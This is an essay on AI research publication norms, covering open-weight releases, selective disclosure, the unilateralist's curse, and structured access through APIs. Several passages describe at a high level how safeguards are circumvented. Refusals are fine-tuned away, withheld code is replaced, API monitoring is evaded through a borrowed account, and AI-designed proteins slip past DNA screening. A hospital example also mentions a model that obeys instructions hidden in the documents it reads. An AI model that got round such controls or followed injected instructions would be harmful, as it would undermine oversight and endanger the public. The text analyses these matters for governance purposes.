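Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Landay describes that power as a few firms deciding who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models carry. Lambert distinguishes this worry from an older belief in freedom, whose holders ask why anyone should control the most powerful technologies at all. He also lists a less idealistic motive, which is that big companies want to lower the price of whatever their customers buy alongside the companies' own products.

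For this purpose, the weights have to be good enough to compete with closed models, and people need computers that can run them. Even then, a company that publishes one model can decline to publish the next. Landay argues that if "open" only means "downloadable", the public has exchanged one set of closed laboratories for another. He wants universities to build leading models and publish everything.

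The history of software gives some reason for caution. Free software began in the 1980s as an ethical movement to give users control of their own computers, and open source followed in 1998 with the more practical claim that openness produces better software. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the free software movement failed in its original aim and freed developers instead of users. Open weights could have the same result, since most people will keep using AI through products run by companies.

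### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, supporters of open models had reason to fear that the American government would restrict them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, and officials accused it of building the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over such distillation (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, 2026). In June, Lambert and Xu had already warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that new rules might ban open models, even by accident.

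On 24 July, twenty-five companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft. The other signatories include Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the campaign with his first post on X, although Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

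The signatories argue that open weights let startups and public institutions use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task, make developers and chip companies compete, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept legal action against unlawful copying.

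OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position against open models. OpenAI and Google nevertheless signed within days. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX, EleutherAI and Lambert's Interconnects AI, but not Anthropic. Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything, and both companies still sell access to closed models.

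Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban. In the reply, Anthropic described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. Amodei doubted that a ban on Chinese models would do much good, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He wanted stricter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

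He rejected the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to deliver.

Both sides therefore oppose a general ban, and they disagree mainly about when evidence is needed. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Since nobody can recall published weights, a model that has caused harm will stay in circulation. This is a reason to test the most capable models before release, and developers can still release those that pass. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

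### Patching a model that others have copied

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which they regard as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The usual objection is that when someone finds a security hole in Linux, its maintainers publish a repaired version and users install it, but nobody can patch a model that others have already copied. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Seger, note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) that open weights allow more open research and testing, but also that copies spread irreversibly.

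Developers can't recall a released model, but they can't recall old copies of Linux either. Software patches work because users want them, and users would want many repairs to models too. Suppose a hospital runs an open model that follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The hospital can fine-tune the model to stop this, or download a repaired version from someone else, without waiting for the original developer. Fine-tuning is less precise than correcting a line of code, but the hospital has good reason to try it.

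The comparison with open-source software fails when the danger comes from the user. A criminal who wants a model to write malicious software has no reason to install a version that refuses, and can keep the old copy. Defenders then have to act outside the model, for instance by repairing the software that the criminal would attack. Zellers's detector is another such defence, since a website can run it without the propagandist's cooperation. In Amodei's example of a pandemic virus, no such defence would be ready in time. The experience of open-source software therefore supports releasing models whose flaws mainly hurt the people who run them, but gives little reason to release models that could do great harm to others.

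### Limits that supporters accept

Most supporters of openness concede that some releases need restrictions. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Zellers found his own vetting slow and disliked having made up the rules alone. He wanted norms that would encourage full reproducibility but discourage publishing an attack before a defence existed. He sketched one scheme in which researchers would upload a smaller model for the community to study, and reviewers would vote on whether to release the full weights.

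In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi attributes much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition to open models to their business interests, but he does not dismiss the safety concerns. He grants that users can get around a closed model's refusals, but he likens the difference between closed and open models to the difference between a pistol locked in a cabinet and one left on the table.

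Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that openness had done much more good than harm for most software and AI, by speeding up progress, allowing outside oversight and spreading control. But they thought that some highly capable models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to release, and looked for other ways to get the same benefits. They would act on expected risks, whereas AI Frontiers asks regulators to weigh "proven risks" against the benefits, which is difficult for a model that nobody has released yet.

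## The case for withholding some research, and attempts to organise it

Supporters of selective disclosure want researchers to publish most of their work, but to withhold all or part of a result when the harm from misuse seems likely to exceed the benefits of openness. The 2018 Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, contains a principle for each side of the dispute. Under one, it is prudent to restrict access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Under the other, AI research should stay open to everyone. Whittlestone and Ovadya's paper is about the tension between these two principles.

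### Waiting, and preparing early

A laboratory that expects to learn more about a danger soon can wait and still publish later, but it cannot undo publication. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could reverse the mistake.

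Withholding research can also do permanent harm. If a withheld method would have helped someone find a drug, the patients who die in the meantime lose as much as the victims of misuse would have. The argument for waiting therefore supports a delay mainly when somebody will use the time to study the danger or build a defence, and when nobody else is about to publish the same thing.

Supporters of caution also want rules in place before a laboratory produces a dangerous result, because by then it has little time to find reviewers or reach agreements with its rivals. The Partnership on AI cites biology, where the United States set up an advisory board on research that could help make biological weapons only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax attacks of the same year. The Partnership would rather AI researchers did not wait for a comparable event. Whittlestone and Ovadya add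 that writing the rules now is worth less if much more dangerous systems are expected to be a long way off.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any member of a group can act alone. Even if every member means well, the group will do harmful things too often, because the member who most overestimates the benefits decides for everybody.

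Suppose five laboratories independently build the same tool, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is beneficial. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With 20 laboratories, that chance rises to 88%. If each of N laboratories has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

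The formula assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, but they read the same papers and talk to the same people. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10% however many laboratories there were, so the true figure for five probably lies between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do it. First, they can share their evidence and reasoning before acting. Second, each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, and raise their standards accordingly. In one version of the model, a lone agent should go ahead whenever it estimates the value to be above zero, but one of four agents should do so only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least the typical error. Third, they can keep their own opinions but let the group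 decide. If the five laboratories in the example followed a majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake before anyone published, and the chance of that is below 1%.

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. Such restraint protects the public only if everyone who could publish takes part, which AI researchers did not achieve in 2019. Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private to support a common norm, but two students released theirs that August.

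The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of five reviewers can block a paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful paper harmful, they will block about 41% of useful papers. Someone who worries about the curse should therefore prefer a majority decision to giving many reviewers a veto each.

The principle would also discourage whistleblowers. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a bias towards acting alone may have helped in the past because scholars were often too deferential. Today's scientists are less likely to be too deferential because they win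 prizes for being first.

Critics have objected to how people use the idea. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that agents who allow for the effect largely escape it, contrary to a common belief that the curse afflicts any group whose members can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideal reasoners, but doubt that people can do the calculation in real cases. AI researchers compete to publish first, so they seem unlikely to correct for the effect without a rule.

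### How openness affects competition

Publishing also helps a developer's rivals catch up. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what this could mean if some developer eventually builds AI far more capable than people. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and ideas. He expected almost any increase in openness to be good in the near term, because it spreads useful technology, but he was concerned about the end of the race to build such advanced AI.

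If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader is only slightly ahead. Suppose the leader finishes a very capable system and needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it. It can take that time if it has a two-year lead, but if its lead is only a few weeks, it has to skip the work or let a less careful rival go first. The leader faces the same choice over a safety measure that makes the system slower. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one will proceed without safeguards.

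Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Openness makes one small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Outsiders can find dangers that the developer has missed, which matters because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success also have less reason to rush. But he rejected the idea that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, partly because systems built from the same published code may all have the same flaw.

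He concluded that developers should share safety techniques, be open about their goals, and become more careful about releasing code and scientific results as the technology gets closer. A laboratory could publish freely now and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness now gives little assurance that it will share the final technology.

Bostrom called this analysis tentative, and it rests on theory rather than data. It applies mainly to leading developers, who have methods their rivals lack. A university group that publishes a small improvement helps everyone about equally and hardly changes the leader's advantage.

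### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of whose researchers had persuaded Leahy to hold back, went much further than OpenAI. In November 2018, its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to researchers' doubts about openness.

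MIRI was trying to clarify the basic concepts needed to build AI that does what its designers intend. It could not tell in advance whether a new concept would only make AI safer or would also make it more powerful, and it gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which makes a computation more trustworthy but never faster. MIRI should publish any results like that as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph alone, but the inventors of image recognition relied on it. A result like that might speed up AI in ways that nobody would notice for years.

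MIRI had other reasons too. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI also thought that its early, half-formed results were of little use to others and took a long time to explain. Both reasons would apply even if the results were harmless, so MIRI's example is little evidence of how strong the case from misuse is by itself. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, and considered this a real drawback.

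In December 2020 MIRI said that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and in 2023 it moved its main effort to policy and public communication. MIRI did not blame secrecy for the failure when it explained these changes. Outsiders haven't seen the withheld results, so they cannot judge whether secrecy contributed to the failure or whether the results were ever dangerous. The same problem arises whenever an organisation withholds research, because only the people who decided to withhold it can check that decision.

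### Why researchers disagree, and what they can choose

Whittlestone and Ovadya think most of the disagreement about withholding research comes from specific beliefs, although some people value openness so highly that they would reject any restriction. People disagree about the risks, because publishing can help criminals, while withholding can leave a few rich laboratories and countries in control. They also disagree about whether withholding works, since another group may release the same thing anyway, and about how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Two researchers who care equally about openness could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model because only one of them expects a rival to copy it within a month. This is a helpful way to describe the dispute because evidence can change such beliefs.

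Whittlestone and Ovadya also break the decision into parts. A researcher has to choose what to release, when, and to whom. Somebody must then decide which kinds of results call for which treatment, what procedure to follow, who takes part, and who runs and pays for the process.

The Partnership on AI lists options for what to release, to whom and when. A team worried about its training data could release a small sample that lets others test the results. It could give a model to selected academics, or to anyone who applies and passes a check. The Partnership distinguishes five approaches to timing.

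| Approach | When the researchers publish |
|---|---|
| Delayed release | Once they are satisfied that protections are in place |
| Staged release | In steps, watching the effects of each weaker version first |
| Evented release | When something happens, such as another group coming close to the same result |
| Timed release | On a date they announce in advance |
| Periodic evaluation | After a review on an announced date, if they then judge it safe |

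A timed release is the firmest promise of openness, but it can force researchers to publish before anybody is ready. A delayed release avoids that, but the delay may never end. The Partnership suggests that researchers who delay publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the paper, so that they can still claim credit. The hash does not reveal the paper's contents, but the researchers can use it later to prove that they had written the paper by the time they published the hash.

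Deciding whom to tell about a finding is often harder than deciding when to publish it. Researchers who find a way to make convincing fake video could warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to build detectors, and asking around may reveal that the method exists.

Different organisations' rules can also conflict. The Partnership imagines a team that withholds its data for safety and then has its paper rejected by a conference that requires authors to publish their data. In another example, a company delays releasing a system to work on protections, and a competitor uses the delay to launch its own without any. Conferences could solve the first problem by changing their rules, but the second requires an agreement between competitors.

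### What researchers said in 2019

Machine-learning researchers were more willing to accept some review than the hostile reaction to GPT-2 suggested. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it in September and October 2019. When asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, 20% agreed strongly and 39% agreed somewhat. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

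Zhang and colleagues had described pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing, so the 59% in favour were not endorsing secrecy. A researcher could support such discussions and still expect to publish nearly everything.

Each respondent also saw three items from a list of seven and said how openly researchers should share them. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said this of the trained model. Most respondents wanted to encourage researchers to share code, data and models but not require it, and academics and company researchers gave similar answers. A laboratory that publishes a paper but keeps the weights therefore breaks a much weaker expectation than one that publishes nothing. However, the survey is old and reached few people who work on products.

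Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents whom they would trust to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Independent scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. The bodies that respondents trusted most had only a small role in developing or managing AI.

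### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a statement, outside the page limit, about the broader impact of their work. The organisers gave little guidance, though they explained what authors of theoretical papers could write if they foresaw no effect on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. Respondents called the statement a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it.

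*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed the statements from all of that year's papers. Authors often discussed privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, and tended to write more about their work's potential benefits than its harms. This is unsurprising, since they were describing their own work to a conference they hoped would accept it. They also wrote the statements after finishing the research, when it was too late to change much. The paper cautions against judging the requirement's full potential by its first year, when authors had few examples to follow.

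According to Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS also rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year after consulting ethics advisers. This was a stronger measure than the impact requirement, which an author could satisfy with a paragraph. The rejections affected what NeurIPS published, though only for a tiny share of the conference's papers.

In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist of questions about reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. The checklist is quicker to complete, and possible misuse is one of many items on it.

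### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI published six recommendations in May 2021, after two years of meetings with researchers. In two of them, it advised individual researchers to discuss the consequences of their work routinely with colleagues and to report more in their papers, including what is new, why they did the work, what could follow from it and how much computing it took. Readers can use the amount of computing to judge who else could afford to build something similar.

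The Partnership suggests that the length of the discussion should depend on the size of the advance. Everyone who works on facial recognition could write the same page about surveillance, so a paper reporting a minor improvement could cite somebody else's analysis. A paper reporting a major advance should explain what its own contribution makes possible. This prevents some repetition, but the Partnership acknowledges that researchers can avoid work by playing down their results.

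Research leaders should ask about a project's consequences while it is still an idea and easy to change. They should also praise people who point out dangers, because researchers may fear losing funding or publications for speaking up.

The last two recommendations are for conferences and journals. Ordinary reviewers should judge how thoroughly the authors have considered the consequences, just as they judge how well the authors know earlier research. A separate panel with experts from several fields should decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full. If it is, the panel could remove some details, delay the release or restrict the code to vetted people.

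The Partnership separated the two tasks so that authors wouldn't suffer for being honest. If a conference rejected papers because of the dangers their authors described, authors would stop describing them. The separation reduces the incentive to stay silent but doesn't remove it, since a frank author may still attract the panel's attention. A detailed list of misuses might also give criminals ideas, so the Partnership suggests that reviewers could read the full list before the authors remove parts of it from the published version.

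The Partnership also considered whether AI needs an advisory board like the one in biology, and found the precedent discouraging. That board once recommended removing details from a piece of research, then reversed its decision after receiving a revised manuscript. It was also an American body, whereas AI researchers work all over the world. The Partnership was a voluntary organisation, so it could only recommend such measures.

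### Conference rules today

The large conferences have adopted parts of this scheme. NeurIPS now uses a checklist to ask authors who release a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse to describe their safeguards. Its reviewers can refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who see nothing in particular to discuss can use a standard sentence.

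These rules make researchers consider misuse more often than they did before 2019, but they have limited power to prevent it. Many authors post a paper online before any reviewer reads it, and a conference cannot make them take it down. Companies can also release models without submitting a paper. The rules have more influence over academics, who need the publications, than over the companies that train the most capable models.

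### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan, released in 2022, was a test of what researchers could do about someone who ignored their norms. Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular videos about machine learning, built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model from EleutherAI on more than three years of posts from a notoriously racist and abusive section of the website 4chan. He let it post thousands of messages there without telling users that a machine had written them, and put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked downloads, but some people already had copies.

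The Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich organised a public statement condemning Kilcher, and hundreds of researchers signed it. The signatories accepted that there might be good scientific reasons to train a model on abusive text, for instance to detect such text. They objected that Kilcher had released his model among people who had not agreed to take part, with no review and no serious purpose.

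The statement could damage Kilcher's reputation but not undo what he had done. It showed that researchers could agree in public about a clear case, which they had failed to do over GPT-2. Agreement was easier because Kilcher had used the model himself in a way most people found offensive. It is much harder to condemn researchers for publishing a model that somebody else might misuse later.

### Proteins that evade DNA screening

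In October 2025 the journal *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) and agreed to let the researchers withhold part of their data and methods. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of dangerous genes, such as those for toxins. To test whether AI could get around this check, the researchers used freely available design tools to rewrite 72 harmful proteins in tens of thousands of ways, changing the sequence while trying to keep the shape, which largely determines what a protein does. Some screening programs missed many of the rewritten versions.

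The Microsoft-led team warned the makers of the screening software before publishing, and most of them improved their programs. The improved programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work. The team tested the proteins only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful in reality.

The published paper describes the problem and the results. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, holds the sensitive data and code under a system called managed access, and shares them with applicants after checking who they are and why they want the material. The checks are strictest for the most sensitive material, and IBBIS can release material to everyone if it stops being dangerous.

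The arrangement avoids several of the problems the Partnership described. The researchers knew whom to warn, since only a small number of organisations make the screening software, and those organisations could fix it. Other scientists know what the researchers withheld and can apply to see it, and an outside body decides who gets access. The protection is incomplete because the design tools are public and a skilled group could repeat the work, but that group would have to start from the beginning and get past better screening.

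### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI companies faced a similar decision about cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the designers withdrew the method the next day.

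Publishing was right in that case because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Attackers gained nothing from the announcement, and the people choosing the standard learned that they should not adopt it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been more secretive about later findings. They told the American government about cryptographic weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. (Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* summarises the report.) In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings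 and were adding safeguards to stop people using their models to develop new attacks.

The NSA went further than Wittmann and colleagues, who finished their protein research and withheld some of the details. It asked the companies to stop looking. The agency is also an unusual choice of supervisor because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American communications, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else repairs. Outside cryptographers have no body like IBBIS to which they could apply for the findings.

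There are good reasons for some delay. Organisations that rely on a widely used code can take years to replace it, and an attacker could exploit a published weakness throughout that time. Very few companies have models this capable, so an agreement among them is easier to reach than one among thousands of researchers, and the unilateralist's curse is weaker while their number stays small.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The HAWK attack supports her argument, because it took only 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, which many governments and criminal groups could afford once they had a comparable model. A pause by two American companies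 would not stop those groups from searching, and it would leave fewer people working on replacements for the codes they might break.

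## The case for controlling access to models instead of information about them

People can use a trained model without learning how it works. By contrast, when a laboratory finds a weakness in a code or a way past DNA screening, the danger is that the wrong people will learn about it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that researchers debating publication norms had neglected this difference. They asked which information to share and which to withhold, but he thinks the main question is how to arrange people's access to the technology.

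### A model as information and as a tool

Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect, copy, change and share them, and can run the model on a suitable computer to do tasks such as finishing an essay or sorting social media posts by political opinion. A developer that offers an API lets people use the model for such tasks without giving them the weights. Shevlane compares API access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the owner can cancel.

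He calls this arrangement structured access. The developer lets people use a model under controls and prevents them from getting around those controls by altering the model or building their own version. Companies that make DNA to order do something similar when they screen requests, since the customer receives the DNA but never operates the machine that makes it.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 does not meet this definition. OpenAI decided which versions people could download and when, but it could not control how they used a version after downloading it.

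### The limits of selective disclosure

Withholding part of the information works well for many facts. For example, a sniffer dog shows the police that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Shevlane gives three reasons why withholding part of the information does not work for a model.

Withholding information about a model can stop people from running it, but it can't limit what they use the model for once they know enough to run it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They were worried that its replies were often biased or offensive, so they published the model without the code that generates text. A language model only calculates how likely each possible next word is, and it needs a short program to pick words one after another. People without that program could not get any replies from DialoGPT, but anyone who found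 a substitute online could get all of them, including the offensive ones. Shevlane allows that people determined enough to look for the code may be more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise and insecure way to control a model's use.

Developers also cannot take information back. They often need to, because it is hard to forecast how people will use a new technology, and a harmless model may become dangerous once somebody combines it with another invention. In one exception, Amazon deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles after finding that it had no right to sell the book. It could do this only because it controlled the software on the device, and Shevlane notes that customers can save their books elsewhere.

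Finally, recipients can pass information on. A developer that sends its weights to ten trusted researchers relies on each of them not to share the file. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it published the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

### Where partial disclosure works

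Shevlane is right that there is no safe middle amount to disclose of a complete model, but there sometimes is for research findings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. One of them, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company published technical details only for flaws that the software's maintainers had repaired. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to release them after a repair.

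This worked because only the maintainers needed the details to fix the software, and because the details would be less useful to attackers once users had installed the fix. The study of proteins that evade DNA screening had the same advantages. In both cases the withheld material was practical instruction, which Shevlane expects to be hard to divide. Success seems to depend on whether good and bad users need the same piece of information, as they usually do when that piece is a working model.

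A developer can also publish some of a model's results while withholding the model. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predicted structures for proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19. The biologists could study those structures, but they could not use the model to predict the structures of other proteins.

### Controls on use and controls on copying

Shevlane divides the controls in structured access into two groups. The first, use controls, determines who may use a model, for what, and what it will do for them. Developers can build these controls into the software, by training the model to refuse some requests or adding a filter that blocks some answers, or into procedures, such as checking applicants. A developer that does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but the model would then be worse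 at all other medical tasks. It could instead leave the model unchanged and turn away applicants who want to diagnose patients.

Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from changing the model or making another like it. Shevlane thinks the use controls depend on them. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the weights and training code, a user can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The user could also train a new model after deleting the part of the training code that penalises unsafe answers. Checking applicants would not help, because somebody else could build the same model and offer it to everyone. A developer that wants its use controls to last therefore has to keep the weights and training code private, protect them from theft, and make distillation difficult.

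These controls are harder to apply to a model on the user's own computer, but some models have to run there. A self-driving car, for example, must carry its model because it cannot rely on an internet connection. Researchers have tried several ways to protect such models. One method, MimosaNet, is meant to prevent fine-tuning by adding weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but ruin it if anybody alters them. Another is to train the model to work well only for someone who enters a secret key. Shevlane calls protecting models this way "an uphill struggle" and prefers to keep the model on the developer's computers.

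### How OpenAI controlled GPT-3

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. It wanted to make money from the model and feared that people would use a downloadable copy to mass-produce disinformation. At first, applicants joined a waiting list. By early 2022, anyone in an approved country could open an account, but developers who built GPT-3 into a product still needed OpenAI's approval before launching it.

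OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as picking out keywords in a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses case by case. Shevlane describes how OpenAI changed its guidelines as it learned what people were building. By 2022 the guidelines prohibited applications that posted on social media or news sites, dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry, or were political.

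OpenAI also refused applications that were too open-ended, because users could get around the other rules through a product that passed any request to GPT-3. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably be acceptable. Its developer could insert each user's question into a fixed text with a few sample questions and answers, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss an American election. GPT-3 would then usually follow the examples. OpenAI could check automatically that the developer was still sending the fixed text.

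Before approving an application, OpenAI's staff might ask for changes, such as requiring users to log in. After the launch they sometimes tested the product themselves. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, too many for staff to read, so OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to look for particular kinds of misuse. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players complained that the filter also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

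Monitoring can miss misuse because harmless-looking text can be part of a deception. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts and published them as if a person had written them. One became the top post on the forum Hacker News. Porr had no account, but a doctoral student who did agreed to run his requests. Porr chose to stop after two weeks, and OpenAI had not intervened. The case also shows that people can share access to a tool much as they share information, although OpenAI could have closed the doctoral student's account.

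To prevent distillation, OpenAI limited how much each customer could use GPT-3 and by default showed only the five most likely next words with their probabilities, because a full list would have been more useful for training a copy. OpenAI could also ban a use that it had previously allowed, but it had a commercial reason not to, since a ban would disrupt its customers' businesses. Shevlane expected it to ask customers to make changes instead, as it had with AI Dungeon.

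OpenAI could only release or withhold each version of GPT-2 for all uses at once. With GPT-3, it could allow some uses and forbid others, and it began to discuss risks it had hardly mentioned before. Its guidelines for GPT-3 covered medical diagnosis, extracting personal information and classifying people by characteristics such as race. GPT-2 could probably have done some of these things too. Shevlane suggests that developers mostly discuss the risks they can do something about, though he acknowledges that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had had more time to think.

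Through an API, OpenAI could also offer the largest model first, watch how people use it, and tighten the rules later. In a staged release, the developer has to guess how people would use a larger model from how they use a small one.

### Papers and methods

An API protects a model but not the ideas behind it. Around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI published papers on scaling laws, which describe how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. These papers showed other laboratories that bigger models were likely to perform better. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before, called publishing them "one of the most dangerous things anyone has ever done". Shevlane heard that OpenAI had delayed these papers and the GPT-3 paper because of such concerns. Several Chinese groups later built models like GPT-3.

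OpenAI's staff found decisions about publishing papers hard to make. Shevlane's interviewee Robin said the papers made the field more scientific, which might help with safety, but might also persuade governments to spend heavily on computing and start a race. Rules about who can be a customer could not settle the matter, because people can read a paper without an account.

Structured access therefore still relies on withholding information. If a developer controls the use of its model but publishes a complete recipe for it, it can't stop groups that can afford the computing from reproducing the model. The developer also has to consider what information users can get from the model. If a customer obtains working instructions for a cyberattack through an API, the developer can close the account but can't recall the instructions, and the customer can post them anywhere. Shevlane accepts that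 deciding what to publish remains important, but his argument makes it a smaller part of the problem.

### The options between closed and open

Developers have more choices than a private model, an API and a full release. Solaiman placed six levels of access on a gradient, based on how developers released systems between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer announces, if anything | DeepMind's Gopher |
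| Gradual or staged | Use some versions while the developer studies the risks of releasing more | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's service and see the results | Midjourney's image generator |
| API | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own computers, without some parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
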